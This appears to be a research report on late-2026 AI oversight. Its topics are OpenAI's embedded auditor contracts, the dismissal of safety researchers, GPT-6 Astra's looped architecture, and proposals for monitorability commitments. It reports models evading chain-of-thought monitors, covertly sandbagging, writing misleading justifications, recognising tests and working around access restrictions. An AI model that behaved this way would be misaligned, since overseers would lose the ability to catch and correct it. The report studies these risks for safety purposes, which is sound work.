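Safety researchers outside the project pointed out that the assessors had less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told National Public Radio that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

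OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask OpenAI to formally confirm what they have learned in informal conversation. The company also presented the contracts as part of its commitments under the White House's voluntary AI accord. The blogger thezvi noticed that it didn't mention Altman's pledge when it did so, and took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge. He was still glad the assessments were happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI to accept them.

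The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised, because OpenAI considered the whole scope of the evaluation to be "part of the training of one model", according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented access that was only initial. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while negotiations continued.

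Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap is. If Meinke's description is accurate, the restriction would severely weaken Apollo's conclusions. A model's behaviour can depend on several stages of training, so someone who sees only part of the RL could miss a reward from another stage, or not learn that the company also trained the model on the outputs of a less readable model. Apollo would also have little evidence about its claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

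Nightingale's researchers predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) describes the same risk. An inconclusive report would still be worth publishing because it would show which of OpenAI's claims no outsider had been able to test.

### The October dismissals

While negotiating these contracts, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three researchers who had worked closely with outside safety organizations. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

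OpenAI gave its fullest explanation on 9 October, in a note that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what it was. They denied dismissing the three, or anyone else, for raising safety concerns.

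The researchers give a different account. Korbak's job included talking to METR. In a post that appears in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had complained about those conversations only verbally, without telling him what he had said wrong or when. He believed the real reason for his firing was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

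Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers said in a joint letter on 8 October that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability and had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that the three had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.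 The three also denied being the source of a press report about OpenAI's less monitorable architectures.

They addressed the letter to board members and OpenAI's safety bodies, and asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models monitorable and support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations. The letter also asked OpenAI to give its staff clear written rules for dealing with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* on his blog thezvi).

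Outsiders still don't know which information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it, which rule this broke or what the further breach of trust was. Parts of both accounts could be true. Balesni might have removed everything he considered sensitive and still have broken a rule that defined "sensitive" more broadly or required someone's approval first. OpenAI might also have used a minor violation as an excuse. Mowshowitz accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal, but he thinks the episode will still discourage employees from speaking.

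Evaluators depend on employees to tell them what to look for. For example, an evaluator who doesn't know that a model uses recurrent depth may not know to ask for its opaque serial depth. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". A METR evaluator had described the same difficulty with questions that METR had to justify in advance.

An approved channel can protect everyone involved if it is specific enough. Suppose OpenAI told its staff in writing that they may answer any question from Apollo about rewards, graders or architecture, as long as the conversation is on an OpenAI computer. An engineer who described a new reward would then know it was allowed, and OpenAI would know where the information had gone. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on employee discussions, and Infobae reports that Apollo must keep a record of formal conversations and do its work on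 OpenAI's equipment.

But a channel open only to approved staff works badly for an employee worried about something the company would prefer to keep quiet. Someone who isn't on the list can't approach Apollo without OpenAI finding out, and after October may well decide not to try. A separate route for reporting false or incomplete answers, like the one Redwood Research proposed for checking architectures, would help if the recipient doesn't have to tell the company who sent the reports.

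### Trusting a conclusion without the evidence

Even a well-designed contract leaves the evaluator dependent on the company. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, but it hopes to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, and the two have not settled the details. That gives Transluce some reason to soften its criticism. Meinke's public complaint suggests that this pressure doesn't always keep evaluators quiet, although he was complaining about access, not a dangerous finding. A company can also choose among several evaluators, so it may replace one that asks for too much with a less demanding one.

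Confidentiality also limits the information to very few people. Apollo's team has six members, who may discuss confidential matters only with authorized OpenAI employees. If a new architecture made a monitor useless, an academic who had spent a year developing that monitor would be well placed to explain the consequences, but the team couldn't describe the architecture to them. The academic might not even learn that the monitor no longer worked, unless the evaluator's conclusion was specific enough to show it.

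A contract could address this by listing in advance a few facts that the evaluator may always publish, as an agreement with a government institute could. None of the published terms contains such a list. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make it easier to compare the restrictions on different evaluators.

The public could also compare evaluators' conclusions. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest RL run, and Chen's reply to Meinke suggests that Apollo has access to the same run. If both found no sign that training had rewarded concealment, the public would have more reason for confidence than if only one had looked. But both would be working from records that OpenAI supplied, so both could miss a grader that OpenAI had failed to log.

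## How GPT-6 Astra's recurrent depth became known

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of its development. Neither OpenAI nor any evaluator had yet described the new architecture. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused but didn't deny that Astra used the technique.

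### How a looped model works

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, runs some of its layers more than once on each token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. It produces a token as follows:

1. The model turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers.
2. These numbers pass through 22 layers in order. Each layer has its own weights, combines information from earlier tokens and transforms the result.
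3. The model sends the output of the last layer back to the first, and the numbers pass through the same 22 layers again.
4. The model chooses the next token and adds it to the text.

The model therefore has the depth of a 44-layer network but stores the weights of only 22 layers. This saves memory, but the model does about as much computing for each token as one with 44 separate layers. Its developers found that a third loop improved performance slightly but wasn't worth the extra computation.

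Loops let a model reason more without writing text. If each layer can do one step of a calculation and each step needs the result of the one before, the 22 layers can do 22 steps in one pass before the model has to write something down. With two passes, they can do 44. In a 40-step calculation, a model without loops would have to write down at least one intermediate result, which a monitor could read, while a model that makes two passes could write only the answer. Real layers don't correspond to steps this neatly, but experiments support the general idea. In a 2025 study that Raschka describes, looping barely changed how much information a model could memorize but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics.

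According to The Information, OpenAI's technique resembles one that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. Their model has two layers at the start, four in a loop and two at the end. The number of loops varied at random during training, and whoever runs the finished model can choose it. With 8 loops the model is 2 + (8 × 4) + 2 = 36 layers deep, and with 64 loops it is 260 layers deep. Using more than about eight loops barely improved its performance on a test of common sense but continued to help with mathematics and coding. With a design like this, a company could greatly increase a model's capacity for hidden reasoning by changing one setting.

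### The dispute before the launch

The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay published the next day, points this out. OpenAI published its own post about Astra on the day of the report. The post promised "additional chain-of-thought monitoring", which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* calls vague.

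Safety researchers reacted with alarm. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His colleague Buck Shlegeris worried that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

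Pachocki replied within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He accepted that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but attributed this to causes other than changes in architecture. He said OpenAI would share more details of Astra's architecture later.

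There is a good case that the change was small. A looped model is not inherently harder to monitor than an ordinary one of the same depth. The essay's author guesses it might be slightly easier, because repeating the same weights restricts what the model can compute. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is still a fairly shallow model that has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks.

Some coverage was also wrong. Kahn's explanation in Fortune implied that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer, but a looped model can still write a chain of thought, one token at a time. OpenAI later published examples of Astra doing so.

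Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed a month later, made statements similar to Pachocki's. Korbak has also warned about declining monitorability, so he is unlikely to have been playing down a serious problem out of loyalty. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, called Pachocki's reply great news.

But the reply covered only Astra's depth at the time. Greenblatt pointed out that it was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked three questions:

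- Could OpenAI run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and get better performance?
- Was Astra's ability to reason without text a large jump, or above the trend?
- Would the new architecture make it natural to increase depth enormously in a later model?

It is also unclear how much a factor of two matters. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, had earlier suggested that a model relies mainly on text if it never does more than 100,000 steps in a row without producing readable words. By his estimate, GPT-3 takes about 400 steps to produce a token, so even 250 loops would stay within that limit. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objected that a limit this high provides little protection. Experts on circuit complexity had told him that a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much.

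The essay about Astra's architecture cites two estimates of how much extra layers help a model, and they differ widely. In experiments on open models, 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the mathematics problems that a model could solve without writing anything down. If loops worked as well as extra layers, doubling the depth would let a model solve problems about six times as long. The essay's author expects loops to help less. The other estimate is that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading a monitor in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task. Doubling the depth could therefore help a lot with silent mathematics and much less with sabotage.

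### The evidence in the system card

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and published a summary, *Safety overview* (2026), the same day. The summary listed the decline in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the detailed results.

The largest change was in CoT controllability. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. For those between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI asked the models a question and told them not to think about it in their chain of thought. The two older models discussed the instruction and the likely answer. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then answered correctly. But answering only required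 recalling a fact, so the example doesn't show that Astra can hide a long calculation.

UK AISI tested how well Astra solves mathematics problems without writing any reasoning first. It estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, more than eight times the 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that its estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Greenblatt also observed that Astra seemed to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". The size of the jump largely answers Greenblatt's second question, but these results don't show how much of it came from the architecture.

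In OpenAI's monitorability tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing at all. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, except on a test involving destructive actions and another using health questions that included a patient's opinion. When the opinion influenced Astra's answer, its reasoning often contained a plausible justification that didn't depend on the opinion.

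A monitor that also saw the model's actions generally did worse with Astra too. One that saw only actions did better, but partly because Astra was caught more often in a test where both models secretly leaked confidential figures and Astra hid them less skilfully.

OpenAI also ran tests that gave Astra a reason to hide what it was doing. It told Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed some attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to evade it. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

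Deliberate underperformance was harder to catch, because a bad answer looks much the same whether or not the model intended it. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly.

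OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult mathematics problems secretly while writing software. A monitor that saw everything always detected this, because Astra needed to write out its working. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside text about something else. Astra may therefore be able to evade monitors mainly when its misbehaviour requires little written reasoning.

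Astra also behaved better than Sol on many of OpenAI's alignment tests:

| What OpenAI measured (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions from a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
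| Caused unintended outcomes in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

OpenAI cited this improvement as its reason for releasing the model despite the decline in monitorability. Most of the rows record what the models did, so they don't depend on the models' reasoning being honest. The last row is weaker evidence because OpenAI used a monitor that read the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour in the coding tasks. A model could be flagged less often because it wrote less incriminating text, even if it behaved no better.

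Astra also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. But a model that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down could also notice a test without mentioning it.

### Capability, architecture or training

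In the card, OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that architecture changes had not caused the rise in controllability, and "fairly confident" that graders had put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI had found that controllability rose during Astra's RL training, which it had not seen with earlier models. The rise was correlated with the ability to work without a chain of thought. OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

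Raschka thinks greater capability explains much of the shorter reasoning, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, but he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. This explanation fits the finding that the monitorability gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it doesn't explain why Astra wrote less when it learned that a monitor was reading.

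In an essay that OpenAI published on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". One reason he gave was that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep the private reasoning free of training pressure. His other reasons were that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and that better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything.

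On 10 November OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which examined these causes separately. Pachocki was one of its senior authors, and Korbak was a co-author for work he had done before his dismissal. The researchers studied how pretraining, architecture, RL and training on data generated by other models each affect two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes.

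| Cause | Effect OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining (lower perplexity) | Improves reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some changes in architecture | Improve reasoning without a chain of thought |
| RL | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Data generated by models | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

OpenAI concluded that models will get harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. This was a marked change from March 2026, when it had described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

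OpenAI acknowledges that the two proxies are imperfect. A model that can disguise its reasoning when asked won't necessarily do so on its own. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. The study is therefore better evidence of what future models could do than of how often they will escape detection.

The study also qualifies Pachocki's first reply. He had written that monitoring was getting worse for reasons that did not depend on architecture, and better pretraining and RL are such reasons. But architecture can make the problem worse by letting a model do more without writing. This is consistent with the system card, where OpenAI ruled out architecture as a cause of greater controllability but not as a cause of the jump in silent mathematics, the ability looping would be most likely to improve.

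All three explanations are therefore probably partly right. Controllability had already risen from 1.7% to 16.1% between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, so unless Sol was looped too, something other than looping was raising it before Astra. The cause of the jump in silent mathematics is much less clear. OpenAI could help identify it by training two otherwise similar models, one with loops and one without, and publishing how each performs when it can't write out its reasoning.

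### What OpenAI left out

By early December 2026, OpenAI had disclosed a good deal about how Astra behaves and very little about how it works.

| Question | What OpenAI has made public |
|---|---|
| Does Astra use recurrent depth? | No categorical confirmation or denial |
| How deep is it? | Within a factor of two of GPT-4, whose architecture is secret |
| How many loops does it use, and what is the limit? | Nothing |
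| Could OpenAI increase the loops after training? | Nothing |
| Does the limit on depth apply to each token or to a whole answer? | Nothing explicit |
| Did graders read the reasoning? | "Fairly confident" of no significant direct pressure |
| How much can it do without writing? | UK AISI's estimate and OpenAI's own description |

In the card's section on data and training, OpenAI only repeats its usual general description of RL, so outsiders have had to guess the number of loops. The essay on Astra's architecture suggests three or four loops, assuming that a looped model would have fewer separate layers than GPT-4. Raschka points out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of an ordinary model with twice as many layers as GPT-4.

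Whether hidden reasoning can continue across a whole answer may matter more than the number of loops per token. If layers at different depths share a KV cache, hidden reasoning can continue from one token to the next, so four loops per token over 1,000 tokens could allow a far longer hidden calculation than four loops alone. The paper by Geiping and colleagues describes such sharing as a way to save memory.

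Some evidence suggests that Astra doesn't do this. Korbak wrote in September that no leading company had yet trained a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at the frontier. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing stored results between loops and found that it made their model worse. But an employee's social media post is a weak substitute for a statement in a system card, and Pachocki's phrase "the depth of the computation graph" could refer to a single token or a whole answer.

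Later publications added more results but did not fill these gaps. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in its November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the new model evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The card also covers a test, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in which UK AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

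This suggests that Astra's reasoning can mislead a monitor by making a bad action look justified. However, OpenAI didn't explain the result or report how many cases the institute compared. The two models are also closely related and may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked UK AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the raw reasoning. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

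### What each channel carried before the report

The last column of this table covers only what is publicly known. OpenAI may have told some of these organizations more in confidence.

| Channel | Access or documents | Was the architecture disclosed before 1 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | No known paper or post about the design | No |
| System card | Published on 3 September | No |
| UK AISI | Tests before release, in limited time | Not known |
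| US government institute | Not known | Not known |
| European Union's AI Office | A report due by the time Astra reached the European market | Not known |
| Apollo Research | Three days with a near-final version, two of them with visible reasoning | Not known |
| METR and Redwood staff investigating the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's internal records of the incident | Not known |
| Independent researchers | No known access to raw reasoning | No known disclosure |

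The European channel is the only one in the table backed by a legal framework. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice, including OpenAI, must send the AI Office a report on each model's evaluations and safeguards. According to TNW, the report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. The samples would help an official check the evaluations but wouldn't reveal a looped architecture.

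Greenblatt's reaction suggests that even people with close access to OpenAI were not necessarily told about the design. He had spent several days there examining records of the Hugging Face attack, yet in September he was asking whether the reporting about Astra was accurate. Confidentiality may have limited what he could say in public, but his questions make more sense if nobody had told him about the design, which he was not there to investigate.

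OpenAI would presumably have published the monitorability results on 3 September even without the press report. Readers would then have known that Astra was harder to monitor but had little reason to suspect a new architecture. The only clue in the card's discussion of monitorability is a statement that controllability had not changed because of "any architectural changes". The leak gave researchers a specific explanation to test, and nine days later Redwood published its proposal for companies to report such changes routinely.

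Leaks are a poor way to disclose technical facts. The source gave neither the number of loops nor any measure of depth, so researchers spent the first hours reacting to designs that were probably much worse than Astra's. Dean Ball, who had proposed a transparency framework with Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024, compared the dispute to arguing about a public company's finances on social media instead of reading its audited accounts. He wanted independent experts to examine companies' architectures and give the government and the public their honest opinions. OpenAI could have prevented much of the confusion by publishing Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 before the leak and stating the maximum number of loops and whether hidden reasoning can continue from one token to the next.

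## Keeping a voluntary promise among competitors

A company that discloses a new architecture while its competitors keep theirs secret may lose its lead and get nothing in return. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, similarly describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Whether a company keeps a promise to disclose its methods therefore depends partly on what it expects the others to do.

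### A two-company example

Companies A and B have each found a useful training method and must decide whether to describe it to outside researchers. A description lets researchers repair their monitoring tools, which makes a serious accident less likely. An accident at either company would hurt the whole industry, so a description is worth 3 points to each company. But it also helps the competitor copy the method, which shifts 4 points of commercial advantage from the company that disclosed it to the competitor. The numbers are invented, and A's result comes first in each cell.

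| | B discloses | B conceals |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| A conceals | 7, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both disclose, each gets 3 points from each description, and the commercial gains and losses cancel out, so each ends up with 6 points. If only A discloses, A gets 3 − 4 = −1 and B gets 3 + 4 = 7. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more point by concealing its method, and the same is true for B. Both therefore conceal and get nothing, although both would be better off if they both disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

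A promise can change the result if others are likely to catch a company that breaks it. Suppose an exposed company would lose 5 points through lost customers, staff and reputation. A 10% chance of exposure takes only half a point off the one-point gain from concealment, so concealment is still worthwhile. At 20% the company breaks even, and at 50% concealment leaves it 1.5 points worse off. Redwood Research suggests staff interviews and a protected reporting route, which would raise the chance of exposure. Part of the penalty might also be legal. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. The agency would have an easier case against a company that had promised a depth figure every six months than against one that had promised to be "transparent".

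Companies gain more from concealing a method when competitors can copy it quickly. If disclosure shifted 5 points instead of 4, the gain from concealing would double to 2 points, and the chance of exposure would have to be above 40% to deter concealment. If copying were so slow that only 2 points shifted, each company would do better to disclose even without a promise. Companies should therefore be most willing to share facts that help safety researchers but are of little use to competitors, such as the ratio of a model's depth to an open model's.

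Real companies face this choice with every new model, so A could promise to disclose only as long as B does. That looks safer than going first, but it may not be easier to agree on. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that a conditional promise to pause AI development requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies rarely do. A conditional promise to disclose would raise the same difficulty. If B published one vague paragraph about its architecture, A would have to decide whether that counted as disclosure.

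Irving defends a limited alternative: one company pauses on its own terms and resumes if the others don't follow. A company could try this with disclosure by publishing depth figures for two generations of models, then stopping if no competitor had done the same. Competition could lead the company to weaken its promise, as may have happened when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

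### Whether openness removes the reason to build opaque models

Quick copying also affects whether companies develop a method in the first place. AI 2040 relies on this effect to argue for making nearly all research public. It says that many AI researchers would be sorry to lose readable chains of thought, but that each company has a reason to study methods that would damage them, because a competitor might do so first. If all research were public, a company would see any serious attempt by a competitor and would not need a defensive programme of its own. A company that went ahead anyway would make its models harder to monitor, and its competitors would immediately share the advantage it gained.

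Private audits would preserve that advantage, because the company would still keep the method to itself. It would also have a reason to persuade the auditors that the method was less dangerous than it sounded.

The argument is strongest for methods that competitors can adopt immediately. A company can add a new reward to the post-training of a model it already has, but a new architecture usually requires training a new model from scratch. If a competitor noticed the design when the inventor began its large training run, then needed a month to understand it and two months to adapt its own systems, the inventor would finish three months ahead. Leading companies now release models every few months, so a three-month lead could last most of a model generation.

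Publication wouldn't equalize data or computing power either. The AI 2040 plan would keep some datasets secret. Running a model's layers twice roughly doubles the computation for each token, so a company with plenty of chips could offer such a model to all its customers while a smaller competitor that knew the design could not. More capable models might also bring in more revenue for every company, even if none of them led. Openness would therefore weaken the incentive without removing it. AI 2040 treats openness as a second layer of defence, behind direct government limits on algorithmic progress.

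Private audits could also be more effective than the argument implies. Part of the incentive to build an opaque model is the fear that a competitor is secretly building one. An auditor could reduce that fear by publishing each company's opaque serial depth without revealing any designs. A company might still hope to profit from an opaque model, but it could no longer claim that it had to build one because its competitors probably were.

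### Promising a result or an architecture

Companies could go beyond disclosure and promise not to use models that are too hard to monitor. Safety researchers disagreed in 2026 about what the promise should cover. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, proposed a promise about results, under which a company would use a model internally only if the model could not complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after testers had tried hard to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use any technique for reading the model's internals that the company uses in practice.

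The tests would resemble SHADE-Arena, with a monitor about as capable as the model. They would measure the model's ability to fool the monitor, not its tendency to do so. Hubinger thinks the hardest question is how to prepare the model. Testers could begin by training it directly to complete the secret tasks undetected, because he expects current models to fail even then. He thinks this approach would eventually be too strict, and that testers should instead put about as much pressure on the chain of thought as the company's real training does.

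Hubinger objects to latent reasoning and to training against the chain of thought almost entirely because they could help a model hide sabotage. If these methods don't do that, as their defenders claim, the tests should confirm it. A company whose model failed the tests could improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor. Hubinger suggested that companies might start with a joint statement or a transparency measure instead of a full ban.

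One critic in the same discussion preferred Hubinger's proposal to no commitment but also wanted companies to promise not to train models that reason mainly in internal states. The company would run the decisive test after it had paid for the model and its staff had worked hard on it. The critic expected repeated arguments over whether the preparation was fair and whether an improved monitor was good enough, and thought the decision would always be biased towards using the model. To undo a change of architecture, the company would have to repeat an extremely expensive training run, so it would probably settle for a little fine-tuning.

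The critic also objected that sabotage tests cover only a few behaviours that researchers know to look for, while a readable chain of thought can reveal problems nobody has thought to test for. Some researchers argue that latent reasoning makes scheming more likely, and a promise about results does not address that risk.

The reply was that a company can more easily keep an architecture out of its next model once it has clear evidence that the architecture made the last one harder to monitor. But that evidence might come too late. The critic pointed out that a new architecture might not change silent reasoning at first, but make it improve faster in later models. Suppose the first models built on two architectures can both silently solve problems that take a person 4 minutes. If that time doubles with each generation for one architecture and triples for the other, the second models reach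 8 and 12 minutes, and the fourth reach 32 and 108. By the time the difference was obvious, the company might depend too heavily on the new architecture to give it up.

GPT-6 Astra's results support the critic's worry about disputes. OpenAI's monitors caught Astra's attacks much more reliably than its deliberate underperformance, so it might pass if "sabotage" meant only attacks and fail if the term included underperformance. According to Zvi, the system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs that the model knows when it is being tested. A model that recognized a sabotage test could deliberately do poorly on it and appear safe. Hubinger's allowance for other techniques would not have helped OpenAI much either, since *astra is hard to monitor* notes that the company had no established method of reading Astra's internals.

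Some evidence suggests that late repairs can work. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, including training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. This makes the critic's "little fine-tuning" look less hopeless. But training caused the damage in these cases, so the result doesn't show that the same repair would work on a model whose architecture lets it reason without text. The repair also trains the chain of thought directly, which OpenAI says it tries to avoid.

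A rule on architecture has a different gap, because a company could follow it while its models became steadily harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models do more without written reasoning as their pretraining improves, which agrees with OpenAI's November study. Hubinger's tests should eventually detect this loss of monitorability, whatever the cause.

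The two promises would also require different disclosures.

| | Promise about results | Promise about architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Main disclosure | The sabotage tasks, how testers prepared the model, the monitor's tools and how often it missed sabotage | Opaque serial depth, and whether hidden states pass from one token to the next |
| Rewards | A checker would need to know how much pressure training put on the chain of thought | Not needed |
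| Earliest useful check | After training | Before training |

The critic suggested another version: companies would promise only to report how monitorable their internal models are, and a third party would review their methods and unredacted results. With no pass mark, a company would have less reason to argue over each score. The reports could also include tests too rough to decide whether to use a model, such as whether investigators notice a fault that another team has deliberately trained into it. This promise would be the easiest to make, but a company could report a terrible result and use the model anyway. Combining it with a limit on depth would give outsiders a fixed rule to check before training and evidence about the model afterwards.

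### Letting competitors use internal models

A proposal called internal model transparency would have companies share their models instead of describing them. Once a company began using a model internally, it would have to let researchers at rival laboratories use it too. The proposal aims to slow the race to automate AI research, in which a company with the best coding model can use it to build an even better one. If Google DeepMind could use Anthropic's internal coding model, for example, Anthropic would gain less of a lead from building it.

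Competitors would learn about the training method only indirectly. Like a government institute, they could test the model's mathematics with its written reasoning switched off. A jump like Astra's would suggest a new architecture, perhaps months before the public release, but would not reveal the number of loops or the rewards. Competitors could learn more from raw reasoning traces, which would also make distillation easier. Sharing a model could therefore harm its developer far more than sharing a depth figure.

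The proposal would also let rival safety teams, and possibly evaluators such as METR, test models that never reach the public. Its author argues that such testers might have found problems in the internal OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face. But a company could offer competitors a weakened version or charge an absurd price, and access could at first speed up AI progress by helping companies that are behind. The author presents the idea as regulation, and if it were a voluntary norm instead, the leading company would bear the largest burden.

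OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a much narrower exchange. On 21 September, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had negotiated a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each would have tested the other's commercial models through an API and kept none of the data. The draft excluded unreleased models, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, so it would have given neither company early warning of a new method. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* reports that it is unclear whether they concluded the deal and that both declined to comment.

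### Joint commitments in late 2026

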